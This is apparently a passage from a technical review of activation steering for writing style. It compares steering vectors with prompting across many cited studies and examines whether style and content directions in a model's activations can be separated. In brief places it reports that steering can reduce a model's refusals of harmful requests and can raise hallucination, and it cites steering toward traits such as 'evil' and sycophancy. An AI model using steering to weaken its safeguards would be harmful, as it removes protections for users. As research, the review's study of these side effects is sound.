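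Chang and colleagues built the measure for prompted rewriting and tested it on 2,048 requests. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but off-target movement improved little with model size. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median off-target movement of the Llama models, at 0.718. When asked only to make a text harder to read, it tended to also make the text more formal.

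Off-target movement would also work as a measure for activation steering, because it needs only a starting point, which could be the unsteered output, and the direction of the requested change. Miscalibration has no obvious meaning here, because a steering strength doesn't specify a target such as a formality of 0.7.

The choice of axes matters more than the formula. Replacing "nurses" with "doctors" barely changes the notice's formality, difficulty, length or vocabulary, so these four axes would miss the error. A researcher could add an axis for unsupported claims, but would then have to decide how to weigh an invented fact against a change in formality. The measure can also reward copying, as a similarity score can, because returning the source unchanged avoids any off-target movement. In a simpler test with two axes, Llama 3.1 8B did this for 13% of requests.

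### Side effects that appear only in harder tests

A vector can pass a wide audit and still fail on inputs that the audit left out. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the term specificity for the requirement that steering change only the intended property. They divide it into three tests:

- General specificity asks whether the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
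- Control specificity asks whether closely related behaviour that should stay the same does so.
- Robust specificity asks whether that related behaviour also survives unusual or misleading inputs.

One of their experiments steered models to be more faithful to a supplied text. The training questions came with passages that contradicted what the model had learned, such as a claim that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. The steered model was supposed to follow the passage and answer Duke.

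In the control test, the model received questions without a passage and was still expected to answer from memory. The robustness test added a distractor, a passage on a similar topic that doesn't answer the question, such as a statement that Kentucky won in 1996. The table shows the share of expected answers before and after steering with an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

| Model | Follows the contradicting passage | Correct with no passage | Correct with a distractor |
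|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

In the first two tests, the steered models followed the passage more often, lost little of their ability to answer from memory, and mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. But with a distractor, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points. The other four steering methods also caused significant drops on every model.

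The vector apparently made the models rely more on whatever text they received, relevant or not. The score shows only that they stopped giving the correct answer, not how often they repeated the distractor. It also requires an exact match, so it could penalise a change of wording, but accuracy without a passage hardly changed, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

Goyal and Daumé steered for faithfulness, but their three tests would also work well for a style vector. For a vector that makes summaries cheerful, the general specificity test would check fluency and benchmark scores, and the control specificity test would check the facts in summaries of ordinary news stories. The robustness test could use articles about disasters, where the requested tone conflicts with the events, or articles that mention several similar companies. Testing only on neutral articles could make the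 vector look much safer than it is.

### Steering against hallucination

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, also tested steering for purposes other than style. They applied five steering methods to three small models, aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or increase harmful answers, and measured the results on 17 datasets. They summarise side effects in a score called entanglement:

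entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)²]

The sum covers the n datasets outside the targeted area. If four scores change by +6, −8, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes improvements count as side effects.

Hallucination proved hard to steer. The researchers tested contradictions of a supplied text separately from false answers to questions based on Wikipedia. On Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, steering did little to reduce the false answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, two methods improved accuracy by 50% over the baseline, but one also reduced contradictions of supplied texts while the other increased them.

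The side effects also differed between models. Steering against contradictions shifted Gemma's answers on political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. Entanglement was highest for social behaviour, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement. It stayed below 2% on reasoning tests, so a developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed most of the changes. Steering can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the developer is steering for another purpose.

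By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that noticeably changed the model's word probabilities on neutral prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. A style vector could hardly pass this strict filter, because it is meant to change the wording of ordinary answers.

They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the ones used to build the vector. For hallucination, this generally worked better than steering every prompt, and it produced only slightly more entanglement than the filtered vectors. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones. Style requests might have the same problem, since a user may want a cheerful tone on any subject.

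The bias experiments come closest to showing what a style vector might do to accuracy, because they were not aimed at factual accuracy either. Steering against bias still changed hallucination rates on Gemma and Qwen, in ways the researchers could not explain. The models' answers were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for the elaboration that a chatty or enthusiastic style can add.

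## Experiments that compare steering with prompting and combine several styles

A test of steering needs a prompted control as well as an unsteered one, because the simplest way to get a cheerful summary is to ask for one. In the prompted control, the same model does the same task with an instruction in place of the steering vector. If the instruction produces the same style with fewer content errors, steering adds little.

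Steering and prompting should be compared at equal style strength, because a faint style is easy to produce without damage. Suppose a prompt raises the sentiment score by 0.3 and adds 2 invented facts per 100 summaries. Steering at λ = 1 also adds 2 but raises the score by only 0.2, while λ = 2 raises it by 0.8 and adds 30. Interpolating linearly to a rise of 0.3 gives about 7 invented facts for steering, against the prompt's 2. The experiments below don't count invented facts this way, though one compares methods at equal coherence.

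### Prompted and steered summaries

Braun and colleagues added a phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language" to their request for a summary. The table shows average results for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Grade level is a model's estimate of the US school grade a reader would need to understand the summary.

| Condition | Sentiment | Grade level |
|---|---|---|
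| Steered negative or complex, λ = −2 | −0.55 | 14.3 |
| Steered negative or complex, λ = −1 | −0.30 | 13.7 |
| Prompted negative or complex | −0.30 | 15.2 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Prompted positive or simple | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Steered positive or simple, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Steered positive or simple, λ = 2 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering generally controls small models more strongly than prompting does. But at a strength of 1 the two methods perform about equally, and the prompt for complex language outperforms both steered settings. Steering is clearly ahead only on sentiment at a strength of 2, where the text is already deteriorating.

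Steering and prompting were about equally effective on larger models, which follow instructions better. Prompting for a topic, for example, had no effect on the 1B model but worked on the 3B and 8B models.

Prompting barely changed the automatic quality scores, but the hand count of contradictions did not include the prompted summaries. The positive prompt's request for "positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints" could itself lead a model to invent some.

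Combining steering with prompting worked best at moderate steering strength (λ). With a matching prompt, a λ of ±0.5 moved Gemma 12B's average sentiment to about ±0.5, compared with a λ of about ±1.5 for the same shift without the prompt. The combination helps because it requires less steering. At strengths above 1, it damaged summaries more than steering alone did.

Even moderate settings can affect meaning. One article reports a warning that the US was days away from causing a global economic disaster unless politicians raised the debt limit. The 3B Llama model, prompted and steered towards complex language at λ = −1, opened its summary by stating that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The summary mentions the condition only at the end and omits the five-day deadline included in the neutral version. The simple version kept the "if". There is no prompt-only version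 of the complex summary, so the vector may not have caused these changes.

### AxBench

The best-known general comparison comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tested a dozen methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its response. An LLM judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

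S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A response that is fluent and full of the concept but only partly relevant to the instruction gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and one that ignores the instruction gets 0. For each steering method and concept, the researchers chose λ on five instructions and tested it on five others. Another language model wrote the prompt for the prompted control. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated this control with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got 1.079 on the 9B model, almost exactly the original score.

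The table gives scores for steering at layer 20. The last row is a 2026 method described below.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
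| Per-token steering at every layer (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting scored 0.894 and the ordinary mean-difference vector scored 0.239, averaged over both models and two layers in each. Raising the steering strength lowered relevance for every method.

The gap is large, but AxBench is a poor proxy for style. Mentioning a bridge in an answer about bread adds content, which a style vector should avoid. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list leans towards individual words and misses broader abstractions. The mean-difference vector was also at a disadvantage because the positive and negative texts used to compute it answered different instructions, so they differed in subject as well as in the concept. The score does not measure whether an answer is true.

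### What later work has changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders. They chose features by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned λ for each feature. Steering with these features came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters when judging steering as a scientific tool, but less to a user, who can just write the instruction.

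A bigger change came from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who asked what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their method therefore sets the strength token by token:

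h' = h + λ c(h) v, where c(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The parameters v, w and b are trained so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. If w · h + b is 1.5 at a token, steering adds 1.5λv there, and if it is −0.4, steering adds nothing. In a casual clinic notice, the push would ideally be strong at "heads up" and zero at "noon", but nobody has tested whether varying the push by token protects facts.

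Heyman and Vandeputte also made the fairest comparison of steering and prompting so far. They searched for the steering strength λ at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared the two methods' trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
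| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained per-token steering, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The ordinary vector performs much worse than the prompt, while the best trained versions match or beat the prompt. Most of the improvement seems to come from training and from steering every layer, because per-token strengths make little difference once both are used. The experiments tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), so they provide evidence about control, not about preserving content.

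The per-token method also beat prompting on both AxBench models because it expressed the concept more strongly, though its answers on the 2B model became noticeably less relevant. Other trained methods have improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the 2B model, well above the 2025 figure, and 0.867 for a lighter method called a shift adapter. Prompting no longer beats every form of steering, but it still beats the mean-difference vectors that most style studies use.

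Comparisons that set a minimum quality can mislead when traits that fail to meet it are dropped from the average. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), raising the minimum from 85 to 90 appeared to improve two steering methods, but only because the trait they handled worst no longer had any acceptable λ and was left out of the average.

### Broad styles and exact wording

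How steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. For example, a broad target was to be more redundant, a narrower one was to restate each point immediately in other words, and the narrowest was to include the characters "(i.e.,". The table gives their results for language features, scored from 0 to 4 as the harmonic mean of style, instruction-following and fluency. Each cell shows the score for a plain prompt, then the score for a mean-difference vector.

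| Target | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad intention | 2.72, 2.98 | 2.54, 2.76 | 2.74, 2.83 |
| Manner of expression | 3.03, 2.78 | 2.78, 2.54 | 3.14, 3.00 |
| Exact wording | 3.21, 0.14 | 3.35, 0.33 | 2.10, 0.39 |

An ordinary steering vector slightly beat the plain prompt on all three models when the goal was a broad stylistic intention, but a prompt with three examples beat the vector on Qwen and Llama. The vector almost never worked when the goal was exact wording, so steering is evidently much better at shifting a general tendency than at producing a particular string of characters.

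*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of the form "You are...". Steering did slightly better on personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for prompting. It did much worse on personas such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Results for style and format cues were mixed. A vector for double spacing worked, while one for capital letters often did worse than the prompt.

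Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, so a Marie Curie vector won't add facts about her life. If so, steering towards a named person risks inaccuracy, since the model may adopt the person's voice without the facts to go with it. But they measured how well answers fitted the persona, not whether the biographical claims were true. They also steered only one layer. In their sweep of steering strengths, personas reached some of the highest peak scores, so the average of 67.1 may partly reflect a poor choice of λ.

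Steering scored much lower than prompting on average coherence (49.3 versus about 88) and relevance (44.0 versus roughly 80). These averages may include very strong settings, since the sweep went up to λ = 20, where both scores approach zero. They therefore don't show how the two methods compare at equal style strength. Steering also raised the hallucination score more than 60 points above the prompted level, so a vector can apparently make a model invent things far more readily than an instruction can.

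### Writing preferences on a new task

Subbiah and colleagues first tested their style vectors on short questions like the ones used to build them. They then applied the vectors to the summaries and to 100 emails, which are closer to ordinary use.

Six preferences were among the ten most effective on both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional expressions were among the ten least effective on both. Some results depended on the model. Emojis worked well on Qwen, and onomatopoeia worked well on Llama. When steering failed, Qwen's output tended to become incoherent, while Llama's tended not to show the style.

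Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for styles that affect the whole text and that models already tend to use. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so a vector applied constantly is poorly suited to producing it. Steering towards capitals succeeded here but failed for Bas and Novak, perhaps because the targets differed. Capitalising a few words for emphasis is probably easier to encourage than a strict format.

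On the writing tasks, more styles lost strength in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and header structure transferred badly on both models, while tweet style became stronger. Scoring may explain part of the change, because the short questions and the writing tasks had different judges and scales. The study also has no prompted control, so it can't rule out that an instruction to use headers would have weakened just as much in summaries.

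### Adding vectors together

Steering vectors that work separately can interfere with one another when they are added together, for example to make an email formal, brief and sceptical. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of combining two vectors. Each cell in the table below gives the average trait score and then coherence, both out of 100. A single vector averaged about 76 for its trait on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

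| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 46.8, 36.8 | 56.5, 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 49.9, 40.5 | 53.0, 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4, 47.9 | 52.3, 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5, 97.0 | 46.2, 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4, 75.9 | 49.2, 87.6 |

Every method cost 16 to 40 points of trait expression. The first method subtracts from the second vector whatever it shares with the first:

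v₂' = v₂ − [(v₂ · v₁) / |v₁|²] v₁

If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then v₂' = (0, 0.8). This stops the shared part from counting twice, but it also removes some of the second style, possibly a lot of it when the styles are as similar as informal tone and slang.

Geometry helps explain the rest of the table. Adding two vectors at full strength pushes the model further than either would alone, and coherence collapses. Averaging them weakens the push. The average of n vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other has length 1/√n, and each style keeps only 1/n of its original strength. With four styles, the total push is half as long and each style keeps a quarter of its strength.

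This fits the results of Subbiah and colleagues, who combined up to four vectors on the writing tasks. Trait scores fell with each added vector, and with four, most methods showed no sign of the requested styles. Coherence, however, rose for the equal-length averages. They suggest raising λ as styles are added, which means retuning it for every combination.

Combining steering vectors looks more promising when the attributes have little to do with each other. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors for output language and conciseness works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. Writing styles may rarely be that independent. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites evidence that addition works when vectors are nearly at right angles, but also a finding that the directions for the Big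 Five personality traits depend on one another. *ORBIT* (2026) replaces addition with a rotation that keeps the activations' length constant, which should avoid pushing them too far, but the output would still need to be checked for factual accuracy.

### The case for steering

The main argument for steering is that λ is easier to adjust by degrees than an instruction. There is good evidence that λ gives some graded control. Sentiment in Braun and colleagues' summaries rose steadily with λ, as did most of the emotions that people rated in Diallo and colleagues' study. However, the useful range of λ is narrow. In Bas and Novak's sweep, trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. The right λ also depends on the style, the task and the number of vectors. Prompts can be graded roughly too, by asking for text that is "a bit" or "a lot" more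 polite.

A second argument is that some styles are hard to put into words. Steering has done fairly well on the best example, a person's way of writing. On Reddit posts, Tran and colleagues found that prompted models copied the sample text or wrote far too much. With three of the prompting methods, letting the models reason for longer made their outputs slightly better at preserving meaning but slightly worse at matching the target style. With literary translators, however, 20 examples in the prompt worked about as well as steering. Heyman and Vandeputte's stronger vectors don't help much with styles that are hard to describe, because they are built from successful prompted responses, which require a prompt that already works.

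Steering takes less work per rewrite the more often someone reuses a vector. Tran and colleagues' method needs 16 generated paraphrases for each new author, but can then use the same directions for any number of rewrites. Subbiah and colleagues note that models can drift from their instructions in long conversations, which may give steering another advantage. They tested only single pieces of writing, so their results don't show whether a steered style lasts longer than a prompted one.

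For now, the most practical use of steering may be to reinforce a prompt. On a test of formatting instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.8% with a prompt alone to 85.5% by adding per-token steering at one layer, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.1% and coherence barely changed. Formatting is easy to check, but following it correctly is little evidence of factual accuracy, so a developer who wants a warmer news summary would still have to check the summary's claims.

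## Evidence from inside the model on whether style and content are separate

Methods that try to steer style alone usually assume that style and content lie along different directions in the activations, so that moving along one doesn't change the other. Some researchers have tested this by measuring the angles between directions and removing any overlap. These tests can suggest why a steering vector changes content, which output scores can't. The evidence is more about truth, and about different aspects of style, than about content in general, because there is no single content direction to compare with.

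### How overlap moves content and how projection removes it

Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, which makes their dot product zero. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The first tracks how good the reported events are, so the content direction is c = (1, 0), and the second tracks how cheerful the wording is. Adding a style vector v = (1, 3) raises the cheerfulness number by 3, but it also raises the events number by 1. Projection subtracts (1, 0), the part of v that lies along c. This leaves (0, 3), which is orthogonal to c. Subbiah and colleagues used projection to remove the overlap between two style vectors.

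The projected vector adds just as much cheerfulness and leaves the events alone.

In this example the overlap is a flaw in the vector, so removing it loses none of the style effect. Some of the effect is lost if the model's own representations of style and content overlap. If the direction for cheerful wording is really (0.8, 0.6), projection leaves (0, 0.6), which moves the activations only 0.36 along the cheerful direction instead of 1. A developer would have to nearly triple λ to get the same style.

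The directions that represent style and content in a model may not be orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost are, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, but style and subject matter are correlated in the texts that models learn from, and a model may represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) shows with a simple example that fully independent control isn't always possible, since three independent concepts can't all be orthogonal in two dimensions and changing one must affect others.

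### Attention heads that carry both style and truth

Shen and colleagues looked for overlap between style and truth in the attention heads of Qwen 1.5 14B. For each head, they trained one probe to distinguish styled answers from ordinary ones and another to distinguish true answers from false ones. The probes detected style in heads throughout the model and detected truth best in the middle layers. Some heads were among those with the most accurate probes for both style and truth.

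Next, they subtracted average activations to get a style direction and a truth direction in each head. On average, the absolute cosine between the two directions was larger in heads on both lists than in the other heads. They report t = 2.71 and p = 0.0011 for this difference, but these values are inconsistent. A t of 2.71 gives a two-sided p of at least about 0.007, and a p of 0.0011 would need a t of about 3.3. If the t is right, the difference is probably still significant, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

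Heads that carry little information about style or truth may also have low cosines because their estimated directions are mostly noise, and noise is nearly orthogonal to almost anything. The absolute value hides the cosine's sign, so the result doesn't show whether styling pushes these heads towards falsehood or truth.

Shen and colleagues also found cosines near zero between the style direction in one head and the truth direction in another. This is weak evidence that edits to different heads don't overlap, because each head's output has its own coordinates until the layer combines the heads. Two edits could still overlap in the residual stream.

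### Removing the style part of a truth direction

StyliTruth, which steers for style and truth at once, separates the two edits in heads on both lists as follows:

1. For each pair of answers with the same meaning, it subtracts the activation on the ordinary answer from the activation on the styled one. The differences form a matrix with one row per pair.
2. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds orthogonal directions in this matrix, ordered by how much of the differences they account for. The first K directions form the columns of a matrix V and span the style subspace.
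3. The method computes P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a row by P removes whatever part of it lies in the style subspace.
4. It multiplies the matrix of differences between true and false answers by P, then applies SVD to the result. The first K directions are the new truth directions, all orthogonal to the style directions.
5. While the model writes, it adds a push along the style directions and another along the new truth directions.

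Suppose the only style direction is (0.6, 0.8) and one truth difference is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so step 4 subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the truth difference, which leaves (0.8, −0.6).

This removes the style component from the truth directions but leaves the style directions unchanged. In the example, the style direction still has a dot product of 2 with the original truth difference. If later layers read truth along that original direction, a style edit will disturb that reading as much as before. StyliTruth compensates by also steering towards truth, along directions that no longer interfere with the style.

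Shen and colleagues argue that the projection loses little information about truth, roughly K/d of it in a head with d dimensions. This estimate assumes that truth has no special alignment with the style subspace, but they use the projection where they found such an alignment. In the example, the projection removes 80% of the squared length of the truth difference.

In a visual check of the separation, styled and ordinary answers had different distributions in the truth subspace before projection and largely overlapping ones afterwards. The projection should produce this overlap by design, because it removes the main differences between the two kinds of answers. The overlap doesn't show that the model's answers stay true.

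The ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is better evidence. In the Chinese test, leaving out the separation cut the share of true and informative answers from 0.50 to 0.32, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The combined score for style, similarity and fluency also fell, from 0.155 to 0.110.

Separation therefore seems to help, but it is less clear why. When both edits act on the same heads, they can partly add up or cancel out, which changes the size of the combined edit as well as its direction. Removing the token-by-token adjustment of strength lowered the truth score even more, to 0.20.

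### The style subspace in DRESS

StyliTruth takes its style subspace from DRESS, an earlier method by Ma and colleagues that aims to separate style from meaning in general. To get pairs with the same meaning, they had GPT-4 rewrite dialogue from Shakespeare's plays and the Chinese novel into everyday modern language. They also had it rewrite ordinary answers to general questions in the target style.

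DRESS then selects heads with probes and uses SVD to find K style directions in each. It confines the edit to those directions and discards the rest of the difference between styled and ordinary text as noise. The push along the i-th direction is

λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢ

Here βᵢ is the average style difference along that direction, and γᵢ is the cosine between the direction and the gap from the current activation to the average styled one. With λ = 1 and βᵢ = 2, the push is 3 if γᵢ is 0.5 and 1 if γᵢ is −0.5. A token whose activation is already past the styled average along that direction therefore gets a weaker push.

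Ma and colleagues hypothesize that the style subspace is orthogonal to meaning. They base this on the near-orthogonality of high-dimensional activations and on the assumption that both texts in a pair mean the same thing. But SVD keeps the largest differences within the pairs, whether those are differences in style or in meaning. If GPT-4 often added an oath or a mention of a nobleman when it made an answer Shakespearean, the "style" subspace could include those additions.

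To check the subspace, they projected styled and ordinary answers onto its first two directions in one randomly chosen head. The two groups had clearly different distributions along these directions, but nearly identical ones along the first two discarded directions. The subspace therefore contains information about style, but it may also contain information about content. One way to test this is to project answers to many different questions, all written in the same style. If those answers also spread out in the subspace, editing it might change what the model says.

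Results from Ma and colleagues offer some indirect support for the filtering. When they edited more heads, fluency and similarity to the unedited answers stayed fairly stable with DRESS but fell with ITI, which edits whole heads without selecting a subspace.

### What the aspects of an author's style share

Tran and colleagues compared the directions for six aspects of style in Llama 3.2 3B, for 15 target authors, to see how the aspects relate to one another. All the directions pointed broadly the same way, so the researchers removed the main shared component from each and studied what remained.

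The remainders were on average 63% as long as the original vectors. The squared lengths of a vector's orthogonal parts add up to the squared length of the whole vector, so a vector whose remainder is 63% as long as the original has a shared part that is 78% as long. The 63% is therefore not the proportion of each vector that is specific to one aspect.

After the shared component was removed, 60% of the pairs of remainders had negative cosines. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.6, but removing their shared part, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Averaging the original vectors gives (2, 0) and loses the differences between them, so Tran and colleagues use a weighted merge instead. Some conflict is unavoidable, however, if the shared component is close to the average direction, because the remainders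 then nearly sum to zero and can't all point the same way.

The remainders carry some style. At a steering strength of 0.5, the shared component alone gave a StyleCAV score of 0.267. Adding the merged remainders raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. On their own, the remainders scored −0.166, so they seem to work only as corrections to the shared component.

Tran and colleagues call the shared component an authorship "backbone", but it may contain much else. The same author's text appears in every subtraction, so the directions would share something even if the aspects had nothing in common. The shared component may include general differences between the author's writing and model-written paraphrases, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. It may also include any content that all the paraphrases lost.

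### How impure contrast pairs put content into a vector

Tran and colleagues measured the purity of their contrast pairs by having GPT-4.1 score how much each paraphrase changed each of six aspects of style, with 200 paraphrases for each intended aspect. In the table, purity is the share of paraphrases in which the intended aspect changed most. The last column gives the length of the remainder relative to the whole vector.

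| Intended aspect | Purity | Relative length of remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.37 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.36 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.55 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.82 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.83 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.83 |

The three aspects with the least pure pairs also have the longest remainders, so part of what distinguishes their directions may come from unwanted changes in the paraphrases. Six aspects are too few to establish this.

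Even high purity doesn't mean the content stayed the same, because all six scores measure style. A paraphrase that changes the vocabulary and drops someone's name could still count as pure. Some of the prompts could also lead the model to change the content. If the original is plain, the figurative-language prompt calls for "rich sensory detail", which the model may have to invent. The tone prompt calls for the opposite tone without telling the model to preserve the meaning.

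To see how such changes enter a steering vector, write the difference between the two texts in pair i as s + eᵢ, where s is the wanted style difference and eᵢ is an unwanted change of content. The average over n pairs is

v = s + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

If the content changes are random, the average of n changes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With the four paraphrases that Tran and colleagues use for each aspect, the average is still about half the size of a single change. If the changes all go the same way, the average doesn't shrink. Suppose that the casual versions of 1,000 clinic notices all mention an illness that the formal versions leave out. The vector for casual style will also push the model towards mentioning illness, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't correct this.

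*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) suggests that a steering vector may work only if the activations behind it express the target concept cleanly. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) shows a way to clean up a vector made from messy source texts. A sparse autoencoder, trained on the differences from individual pairs, splits the mixed vector into components with more consistent meanings. A developer could then keep the stylistic ones.

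A more direct approach is to hide important facts during steering. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) replaces names, order numbers and products in customer messages with placeholders, steers the model on the masked text, then puts the real values back. Across six Llama models, this recovered more of the verified details than steering alone, but the improvement was small (Cohen's d = 0.225) and overall recovery was modest. Placeholders also protect only the details they replace, so a sympathetic reply could still promise a refund that nobody approved.

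### Comparing activations on the same text

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, try to avoid contrast pairs. They call the leakage of meaning into a style vector "content pollution" and aim to prevent it by using the same text on both sides of the subtraction. First, they fine-tune a small set of added weights, a LoRA, on text in one style. Then they run each text dᵢ through the model with and without the LoRA and subtract the average activations:

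Δᵢ = f(model with LoRA, dᵢ) − f(model without LoRA, dᵢ)

They do the same with a LoRA for the opposite style and reverse the sign of those differences. To reduce noise, they keep only the eight main components of the combined set and take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Unusual texts shift the median less than they would shift an average.

Using the same text removes differences between inputs, but the LoRA could still learn content. If its formal training texts are mostly about law and its informal ones about football, it may shift the model towards legal subjects as well as formal language. Wang and colleagues add a training objective that pulls texts in the same style together and pushes different styles apart. This should favour features common to many subjects, but it can't separate a style from a subject that always accompanies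 it.

The claim that Causal-Steer produces a "pure style vector" is based on evaluations of the output, not on a measurement of the content in the vector. GPT-4.1 rated steered answers to everyday questions for relevance, fluency, scientific accuracy and difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. Three people also ranked three methods' answers to 50 questions. They ranked Causal-Steer's answer first 65% of the time when the target was complex language and 59% when it was simple language. These rankings combined style with overall quality, so they don't isolate content either.

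The ablations give modest support to the same-text comparison. When Qwen2.5 7B was steered towards complex answers, removing the comparison lowered accuracy from 8.59 to 7.95. For simple answers, removing it lowered accuracy only from 6.85 to 6.67, while removing the step that keeps the main components lowered it to 5.20.

When Causal-Steer made Llama 3.1 8B's answers simple, they scored 4.06 out of 10 for accuracy. A method that interpolates between fine-tuned weights scored 7.26, but its answers were somewhat less simple and only about a fifth as long, which left less room for mistakes. Causal-Steer's low score suggests that its vector changed more than style. However, conceptual complexity is not purely a matter of style, because an explanation for a beginner has to contain different ideas from one for a physicist.

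One printed pair of answers from Qwen shows the problem. Asked whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time, the model answers at a moderate setting that they can, because their energy contributes to the curvature of spacetime. The simple version also mentions this, but concludes that static fields "don't usually warp time and space themselves". In general relativity, the energy of a static field also curves spacetime slightly.

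When Wang and colleagues steered for formality and complexity together, raising either one also tended to raise the other. They attribute this to a natural association between advanced ideas and formal language. The two vectors may overlap, or the model may link the two properties in later layers, and we can't tell which from the output scores. A test in German suggests a similar link. When the model was steered towards informal language and asked whether there would be another financial crisis, it wrote about kindergarten friends building a giant sandcastle.

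### Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

A style vector that is orthogonal to content at one layer may still change content at a later layer. For example, if the style vector is (0, 1), the content direction is (1, 0), and the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, the style vector becomes (0.5, 1), which also changes content. Real layers are more complicated because the vector's effect also depends on the rest of the text.

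Steering style can also change content through the words the model has already written. Suppose steering changes only the opening of a news summary, from "The airline said" to "Great news from the airline". The model then continues from that opening, so it is more likely to describe a pleasant event, even if the original edit contained no content.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether properties that a model represents separately can also be controlled separately. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then looked for features that represent these properties in two small models. Most features responded to only one property, which would normally count as good separation, but steering the best feature for one property often changed several other properties.

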